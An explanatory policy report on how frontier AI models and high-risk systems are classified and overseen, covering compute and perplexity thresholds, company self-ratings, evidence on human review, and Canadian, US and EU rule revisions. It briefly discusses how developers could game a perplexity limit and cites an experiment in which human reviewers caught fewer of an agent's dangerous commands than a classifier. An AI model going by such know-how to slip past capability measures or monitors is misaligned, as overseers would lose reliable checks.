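Anthropic made similar decisions without a formal cyber threshold. It first gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations that secure important software. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that by October the company's generally available models blocked most cyber work, but vetted security professionals could apply for one of three levels of wider access. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay in January.

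In practice, both companies judge whether a model is dangerous by what it can do, and decide who gets what access by who the users are and what they will use it for. The hospital's security team can have the full model if it proves its identity. This is a sensible way to reduce over-inclusion, but it favours organisations that can pass vetting. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model just as much but find it harder to qualify.

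### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act also has a category for frontier models, separate from its list of uses. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate and test it, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

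A common rule of thumb estimates this number as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25 and is above it, although users might struggle to tell the two apart.

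The legislature chose compute because it was a reasonable approximation of capability when it wrote the Act, and because a provider can calculate it before training starts, and so find out whether the rules apply before building a dangerous model. By contrast, OpenAI could establish that Astra might qualify for its Critical category only by testing the model, after much of the development that the category is supposed to govern had taken place.

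Compute becomes a worse guide to how dangerous a model is over time. Developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a later model can be dangerous even if it falls below the threshold. Training runs also grow, so models that are no longer near the frontier end up above it. Few models had passed the threshold when the legislature settled on it, but the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025.

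Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. In its April tests, the UK institute found that Claude Mythos Preview kept getting further as testers let it use more computing on an attack, up to the limit they had set, even though its training compute stayed the same.

The Act allows for some of this. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its test results and number of users. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law under a power the law gives it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission does not appear to have changed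 the threshold so far, so 10^25 still applies.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

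For a text of N tokens, the definition is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

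Perplexity has several advantages as a basis for setting limits. Developers can track it during training, before a model can do anything dangerous. It responds to better methods as well as more computing, while the European threshold counts only computing. It also never becomes too easy for models, as the UK institute's small network did within months.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make the model far better at a long job, such as finding flaws in software, without making it any better at predicting text.

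Suppose two companies start from models with the same perplexity, and one then trains its model for months on security tasks. Both models would be equally far from the limit, but only one might be able to break into a hardened network. Companies could also game the measure, because perplexity depends on which text the model has to predict and how the developer divides it into tokens. A company could pick favourable text or train on something very similar. An outside body could prevent the simplest tricks by testing models on a secret text and measuring perplexity over a fixed unit, such as the character.

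Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only measure, because a company under a perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to focus on the kind of training that the limit ignores. The objections are weaker against using perplexity as an early signal. A sudden fall in perplexity could oblige a company to run the slower and more expensive tests of what its model can do, just as the European figure creates a presumption that a company can then dispute.

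### Classification by the US government

In June 2026 the United States classified some models without a published threshold. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

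Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description fits because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will think hard before it refuses a voluntary request.

Case-by-case decisions are as flexible as Kaplow's standards. Officials can also act within days and use secret intelligence that companies lack. But a company can't learn much from earlier decisions without knowing the reasons for them. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

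Secrecy makes even a correct decision harder to trust. The government that imposed the export controls was also in court with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute influenced the controls, but without published criteria, Anthropic's customers and competitors have no good way to rule it out.

### Companies that rate their own models

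An obvious objection to the companies' frameworks is that the company deciding whether a model is dangerous also profits from selling it. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July, a month before the company had to rate Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

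Companies can also rewrite their rules as their models approach the limits. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Some experts praised the clearer categories in the April revision, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July. Some revision is unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could have written a good definition of an AI system that replaces a research department. But when a company changes a threshold shortly before crossing it, it is hard to tell whether the change reflects something the company has learned.

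OpenAI's best answer is that it gave its own model, Astra, the highest rating, paused work and accepted delays. The UK institute's results make the cynical explanation, that OpenAI called the model dangerous to advertise it, less convincing.

Both companies also say that outsiders should have a larger role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

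Anthropic's current commitments are much weaker than that. The company must obtain an outside review only if a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that an outside expert would need. Anthropic judges whether a model has passed that threshold, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. The conditions of a review are fairly strict, since reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements.

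Under these frameworks, a developer's executives make the final decision about a release, even if an outside assessor finds a Critical capability in a model the developer rated High. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, and agreed with the company's rating.

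## One human-review rule in different settings: what studies found

Laws and companies use different criteria to decide that a system is high-risk, but they usually then require someone to oversee it. A single article of the EU's AI Act applies this requirement equally to mortgage models, hospital triage queues and the software that closes lift doors. Researchers have tested human review in several such settings, and the results differ enough to cast doubt on any rule that simply requires it.

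### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
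- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Providers can build the means of oversight into the product or tell the deployer what to put in place. Either way, the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The mortgage model might require a loan officer who reads every refused application, while a stop button and an engineer who checks the logs may be enough for the lift doors. The article sets no standard for how long a reviewer should spend on a file or what share of errors they should catch.

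The EU AI Act is more precise about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if this requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match can do some of its worst harm when these authorities act on it.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI failures, points out that the article requires overseers to have a capability, but regulators mostly see procedure. They can check more easily that a bank appointed and trained an overseer than that the overseer would notice a bad refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act gives providers the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, which neglects design and context as causes of it.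 For example, a provider can warn a benefits official about the bias but can't reduce the official's workload of forty files.

### Green's 41 policies

Governments were writing rules like this well before the AI Act. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 of them to see whether people can do what the rules expect. He searched for recent laws and guidance, and added manuals, policies and court rulings on controversial American software: tools that score criminal defendants, and the Allegheny County Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. He then sorted the documents by their central principle.

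| What the policy does | Number | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation | A token reviewer is enough to avoid it |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | The Wisconsin ruling on risk scores | People tend to override the software in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the policies defines it, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

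Rules for human oversight usually require that people can override the system, understand it and make a habit of not relying on it. These requirements make up most of Article 14's list. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check.

Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes bad software look acceptable and shifts the blame to the people using it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and so did the police chief, who has himself said that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling. The court accepted the risk score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it, but the score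 is useless if it never changes a sentence.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why the software suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and continue with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would keep records of overrides and check them for racial disparities.

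He would let software decide mostly or entirely alone when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and keep it out when it is poor and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In between, people would decide unless tests showed that the software improved their decisions.

### Replies to Green

Some researchers think Green's evidence shows that overseers often lack what they need, and that this can be fixed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) name four conditions: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that someone who meets all four is generally suited to reducing the risks, and suggest that Article 14 would benefit from conditions like these. Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well, but doesn't cover whether employers reward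 overseers for approving quickly.

Green's demand for experiments also works better for some decisions than for others. Researchers can count the errors a doctor catches when checking scans for a torn ligament, because each scan has a right answer. Whether to investigate a family is partly a question of values, so researchers can't score that decision until somebody has settled what the right answer is. His approach also puts the burden of proof on new software and none on the officials it would assist, who may be less accurate.

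Green's argument about legitimacy, that even perfect oversight would help agencies defend unjust systems, seems to go too far. Any safeguard that works makes a system easier to defend, and usually it should. His argument holds for uses that would be wrong even if the software never made a mistake, which is how some critics see police use of facial recognition.

None of this answers his basic complaint that governments rely on human review without checking whether it works. Later experiments have mostly strengthened that complaint.

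### Scans, bail, child welfare and hiring

Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, with and without AI. Automation bias, or following the AI when it was wrong, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This doesn't show that they made more errors with AI than without it. If, hypothetically, they made 100 errors without AI and 40 with it, including 18 from automation bias, the AI would still have reduced their errors by 60.

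The harm is clearer when researchers look only at cases the software gets wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

For court decisions, the same book describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen. Participants read a defendant's pretrial file, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without, and made a decision. According to the book, the score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Green is a little more positive about this line of research, saying that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions but that they usually depart from it at the wrong times.

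In several parts of the United States, judges have frequently detained defendants whom the software recommended releasing. Green counts this as harmful, although some of those judges may have had information the software lacked, and nobody finds out whether a detained person would have fled. It is harder to excuse that judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

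Police in London made the opposite mistake. They judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as the matches really were.

The most encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, where an evaluation of the child welfare tool, which Green also cites, found that staff overrode many of its errors. One likely reason is that they could compare the score with the details of the allegation. A police officer with a blurry image and a suggested name has much less information to check the suggestion against.

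The best evidence on hiring comes from a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others got a generic one that discriminated. The question was whether reviewers would stop discrimination, so the important measure was how readily they followed each system. They were equally likely to follow both.

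The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that published an early account of the study, reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice, so they weren't simply deferring to a machine. In a later account, the EU Policy Lab (2025) added that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. A reviewer who ignores the software does give the applicant a human decision of a sort, but if that reviewer is prejudiced, they can undo the work of making the software fair.

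Reviewers copied the machine in some of these studies and disregarded it in others. A warning about automation bias, which Article 14 emphasises, might help the London police officers. But it could easily worsen the judges' and recruiters' decisions by encouraging them to rely more on their own judgment, which is already the problem.

### What 106 experiments add up to

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of about 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

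People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement described in most oversight rules.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows both effects with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

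| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In each task, the AI was wrong in 27 cases out of 100. In the bird task, the final answers were wrong in 10, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. In the hotel-review task, the final answers were wrong in 31, so people introduced four more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits the bird result well.

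The results behind these averages varied enormously between studies, and the experimenters didn't choose their tasks to represent real workplaces. The systems tested are also old, and AI has improved a great deal since June 2023. Software will therefore outperform people in more and more settings, and those are the settings where human review reduced accuracy. The newest large test of reviewers, Anthropic's experiment with people approving an agent's commands, is consistent with this, since the reviewers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the company's classifier did.

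In September, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offered a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most had given people little chance to learn. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

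The difference between experiments with and without feedback was largest when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero. Explanations may help little until people have learned from experience when the AI's explanations accompany wrong answers.

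This evidence is promising but not yet proof, as Berger and colleagues say. No experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too.

If they are right, review should work better in professions where people learn whether their judgments were correct, which has little to do with risk. A radiologist can hear from the surgeon whether the ligament was torn. A loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a recruiter never sees a rejected candidate at work. A bank could get some of this feedback by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, but it would have to accept the losses.

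### What is left for a less accurate reviewer

A simple condition shows how hard the reviewer's job becomes as the system improves. Keep p (the system's error rate) and r (the share of errors the reviewer corrects) from the earlier formula, and let f be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review increases accuracy only if

p × r > (1 − p) × f, or r / f > (1 − p) / p

To fix more errors than they introduce, a reviewer has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one if the AI is wrong in 27% of cases, and more than 99 times as likely if it is wrong in 1%. Few people can tell wrong outputs from right ones that well on a task the AI already does better than they do.

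Rare errors also make people less watchful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that people are badly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and lose expertise when software does most of the work. They cite a 2025 study that raised the concern that using AI had eroded the skills of doctors who perform colonoscopies. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors, they may therefore get worse at it every year.

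But the condition depends on telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a person can sometimes do that without being better at the task than the system. Suppose an AI reads scans correctly 99% of the time, and all its errors involve patients with metal implants. A nurse who can't read scans but knows who has an implant could send all the misread ones to a specialist. The nurse has information the system lacks, and this kind of information may also have helped the staff in Allegheny County. By contrast, the crew of the Patriot battery in Kuwait had little information beyond the classification they were supposed to check.

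It also helps if the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the machine's. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the result. Berger and colleagues report that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is a well-established way to get better results than either alone. But a person then has to do the whole task, so a hospital that bought the software to save its doctors' time would save much less.

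Some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary second scan, the reviewer of the 99% accurate system has to be only about five times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one for overrides to do more good than harm. A hospital could therefore let reviewers order further tests whenever they disagree with an all-clear, but not let them cancel tests the system recommends.

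The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Some agencies add effort by requiring staff to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. That may be sensible where staff override badly, as many judges seem to, but it will probably discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

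A reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system, since without it they can only watch. But the example of judges, who have more of this authority than almost anyone, shows that it isn't enough.

When a person has no extra information and is worse at the task than the system, checking outputs one by one is a poor use of their time. They may do more good by watching for patterns across thousands of cases, such as a hiring tool that has started to reject everyone from one school, or by deciding whether to use the system. A defendant's claim to be sentenced by a human judge doesn't depend on whether the judge is better informed or more accurate than the system.

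### One scale for every sector

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose to match oversight to risk on a scale that any sector could use. An organisation rates the system's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong one as low, medium or high. The consequence rating takes in how severe the harm is, how probable it is, and whether anyone would detect the error in time. A three-by-three grid combines the two ratings into a level of risk, and each level has a form of oversight. Their own examples come out like this:

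| System | Influence | Consequence | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending whether to approve a bank loan | High | High | Human in command |
| Predicting which students will struggle or drop out | High | Medium | Human in the loop |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Human on the loop |

This is useful for an organisation that has fifty AI systems and doesn't know where to start, because it would direct most of the attention to the loans and very little to the appointments. It also includes whether anyone would detect an error, a useful factor that many legal categories lack.

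The scale's ratings depend on local judgment, so they can differ between settings. A missed appointment is a nuisance at a dental clinic but could be fatal at a cancer clinic. Even Kandikatla and Radeljić reach different answers, saying elsewhere in the paper that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop, who approves each decision. They also place medium risk in two bands, one with a human in the loop and the other with a human on the loop, who only watches, so the organisation has to choose between them.

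Time is a more serious problem, as it was for the warship. The proposed rule would require a human to confirm a self-driving car's safety-critical manoeuvres, such as avoiding a collision, or to have strict authority over them. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 30 metres for every second the driver takes to confirm.

The grid also measures how much protection a decision needs, and is based on the assumption that closer human involvement will provide it. If a fake review could ruin a business, the grid would require more human control, but human control lowered accuracy in the hotel-review experiment. Before using such a grid, an organisation would also have to check something the grid leaves out, which is whether its reviewers improve this system's decisions.

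### Designing oversight case by case

Gaube and colleagues come closer to asking that question. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of specialists from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. To monitor a system, overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action must still be available.

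They also divide the work among at least three layers. People in real-time oversight correct individual outputs. Those in systemic oversight look at combined results, often over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Those in compliance oversight enforce legal and contractual duties. This answers part of Green's criticism, because a person reviewing individual outputs no longer has to find a bias that only shows up across many cases.

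They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the checking to the other. The same could happen with the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14, although requiring them to do so separately should help.

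The trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet compared whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents than those that don't. Using the template also takes expertise in the task, the technology and the law, which a small town's housing office may not have.

On the single scale, the benefits office whose officials read AI summaries of medical reports would probably decide that it needed a human in the loop, which it already has. With the template, the office would also have to ask how many minutes each official has per file and whether the original reports are easy to open. Under systemic oversight, a second team could reread 50 complete files a month and count the cases in which a summary left out something that would have changed the decision. That would show whether officials had stopped checking as the summaries improved.

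The framework sets no threshold for how many such cases are too many. If the team finds three in 50, the office could give officials more time, pay for better software or go back to reading the reports. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight isn't achievable. Under Green's proposal, the office would have had to address that question publicly before buying the software.

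## How Canada, the United States and the European Union revise their categories

A list of high-risk decisions can become outdated as software changes, so governments also need a way to revise it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, studied programmes that commit in advance to revising their rules and produce the knowledge needed to do so. They found few such programmes in American environmental, health and safety regulation. The national air quality standards come close to this model. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them at least every five years, with advice from independent scientists, but the agency has often missed the deadline, and campaigners have had to sue to make it finish its reviews.

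Canada schedules reviews of its scored questionnaire. The US government replaced its whole policy for federal agencies after a year, and the EU lets the European Commission edit a list that the legislature wrote.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's rules bind federal departments, not private companies. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, as a decision on a permit or a benefit does. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules also cover systems that only support a decision. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer, as a lender might try under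 Article 22 of the EU's privacy law.

The department fills in a questionnaire before it uses a system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk points come from six areas: the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the type of decision (8), its impact (52) and the data (55). The score as a percentage of the 169 points determines the impact level, which determines the department's duties.

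| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who approves the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | No special approval | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | No special approval | Software |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | The department's top official | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | A person |

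The last two columns follow the 2023 text. The department amended the Directive again in June 2025, but the summary in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions no change to the rule on human decisions.

A hypothetical system for deciding disability benefit applications scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 32 for impact and 29 for data. The total is 95 points, or 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. At that level, an official must make every final decision.

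Safeguards can change the result. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, which means 62 of the 77, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 / 169 ≈ 48%

The system is now at Level II, so the software may decide alone. With 61 safeguard points there would be no deduction, and the official would still have to be involved in the decision. Any system with a risk score between 51% and about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II through the deduction.

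There is some sense in this, because a good audit trail and a working appeal process do reduce the harm an error can cause. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and the 62nd point might come from a question about consultation, which has little to do with whether the software decides correctly. The Commission takes a stricter line in Europe, where a provider can't use safeguards to take a system off the list. (In Canada, carrying out the safeguards that a level demands doesn't lower the level either, unless the department completes a new assessment.)

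The weights are a bigger problem, because data counts for slightly more than impact. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no other points, would score 60 of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. Real systems always score points in other areas, so this exact case won't occur, but severe harm alone does not guarantee that a person makes the decision.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but it also means that unknown risks get the lowest score. The department has to complete the questionnaire again before the system goes live, and by then it should know more.

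### Four Canadian reviews

When Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, it required the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to review it every six months. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists the reviews up to that point, and the government's progress page gives the dates of the amendments.

| Review | Result |
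|---|---|
| First, 2020–21 | Amendments on 1 April 2021 that clarified the duties and strengthened transparency and quality checks |
| Second, 2021–22 | Guidelines on how to interpret the Directive |
| Third, 2022–23 | Amendments on 25 April 2023 that extended the Directive to decisions about the government's own staff |
| Fourth, 2024–25 | Amendments on 24 June 2025 that made senior officials more accountable, strengthened testing and added detail to the questionnaire |

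The six-month schedule called for about eight reviews between April 2019 and April 2023, but the Secretariat carried out only three. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies that does not represent the government's views, explains why. The first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalise, and federal use of AI had changed significantly by the time they came out. Departments had published only five assessments, so there was little to learn from. Frequent changes also made it harder for departments to plan. The small team in charge was nearly always in "review mode", which left it less time to help departments comply.

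The staff proposed reviewing the directive every two years and letting the government's Chief Information Officer order extra reviews. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced both changes. The new interval has worked much better. The fourth review began in the summer of 2024, and its amendments came 26 months after the third set.

The third review also made the biggest change to the category. The Directive had covered only services to people outside the government. Then journalists reported that automated systems were shortlisting candidates for executive posts in the public service, and Bitar and colleagues argued that leaving such systems out could damage public trust. The 2023 text covers hiring, performance management and security screening. The government allowed six months to adapt new systems and a year for existing ones,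 which seems a reasonable way to give the people who have to apply the new category time to prepare.

The same review addressed how much a system must influence a decision to be covered. The old text covered systems that "recommend or make" a decision, and some readers concluded that software with a smaller role was exempt. The staff wanted to include any system that could influence the outcome, even one that only recognises text in a client's documents. The EU would probably exempt that tool because it performs a narrow procedural task. Canada includes it and relies on the levels to keep the tool's duties light, so there is less reason to argue about whether a system is covered.

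A system's level can also change without an amendment to the Directive. A department must update its assessment when a system's functions or scope change. For instance, if officials let a program reject applications that it used to pass to them, the department has to answer the questions again. The Secretariat can also change the questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team has altered the scoring over time and calls the questionnaire a work in progress. A department that repeats its assessment could therefore get a different level for a system that hasn't changed.

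The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in 2024 that departments record every time an official overrides the software, and use those records to find and correct problems. Most governments leave out this part of planned adaptation. Without such records, officials conducting a review every two years can collect opinions about human oversight but can't tell whether it works.

### One American policy replaces another

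In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set up two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A system could be both. The memo listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI in either category or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

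President Trump ordered a new approach to AI on 23 January 2025, and on 3 April OMB issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo rescinded the old one outright, according to the law-firm alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. It has one category, "high-impact" AI, which includes decisions about civil rights and privacy, access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment, and human health and safety, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025). The firm describes the earlier policy as "multi-tiered", which is a little misleading because the old categories separated two kinds of harm and did not rank them.

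The central test hardly changed, since both memos require the output to be a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. If a federal agency gives a ranking tool half the weight in choosing candidates, the ranking is very likely a principal basis. But if the tool gets 15% of the weight, the agency can argue that it isn't, much as an employer could under the standard Colorado chose.

The new memo also keeps a list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In health care, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, these include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, as well as the medically relevant functions of devices. A federal veterans' hospital that used the program that recommends a single antibiotic would therefore have to presume it was high-impact, even though the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against such a program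 in some circumstances. The FDA's policy governs what a company may sell, while the memo governs what an agency must check before relying on a program.

The safeguards changed more than the category. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must still provide human oversight and offer people a remedy or an appeal, and must stop or pause any high-impact system that doesn't comply. But the revised policy drops the old memo's separate duties for rights-impacting AI, which included checking for algorithmic discrimination and, where practicable, letting people opt out in favour of a human.

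Under both memos, an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The second ground is broad enough that an agency with too few trained reviewers might invoke it. The main check on this power is that agencies must publish their waivers and their decisions about risk, with reasons, and list their uses of AI at least once a year. In the first inventories under the old memo, released in December 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classified 227 as affecting rights or safety. Later counts use a different definition, that of high-impact AI, so a change in the total could reflect the new wording as much as a change in what agencies do.

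Replacing the whole policy was fast, taking ten weeks from the president's order to the new memo, while Canada's first amendments took more than 18 months. A single category is also simpler to apply. When a hospital's triage software can both endanger patients and treat some groups unfairly, an agency no longer has to work out which set of safeguards each problem triggers.

But the old safeguards had been mandatory for only four months, too short to learn whether they worked. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies had 365 days to document compliance with the new ones, so a system that should have met the old standard in December 2024 had until April 2026 to meet the new one. Replacing the whole policy also made it easy to drop the opt-out and the discrimination checks along with a confusing pair of labels, without defending each change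 separately. The next president could rewrite the policy just as quickly, and an agency that expects this has little reason to invest in careful oversight now.

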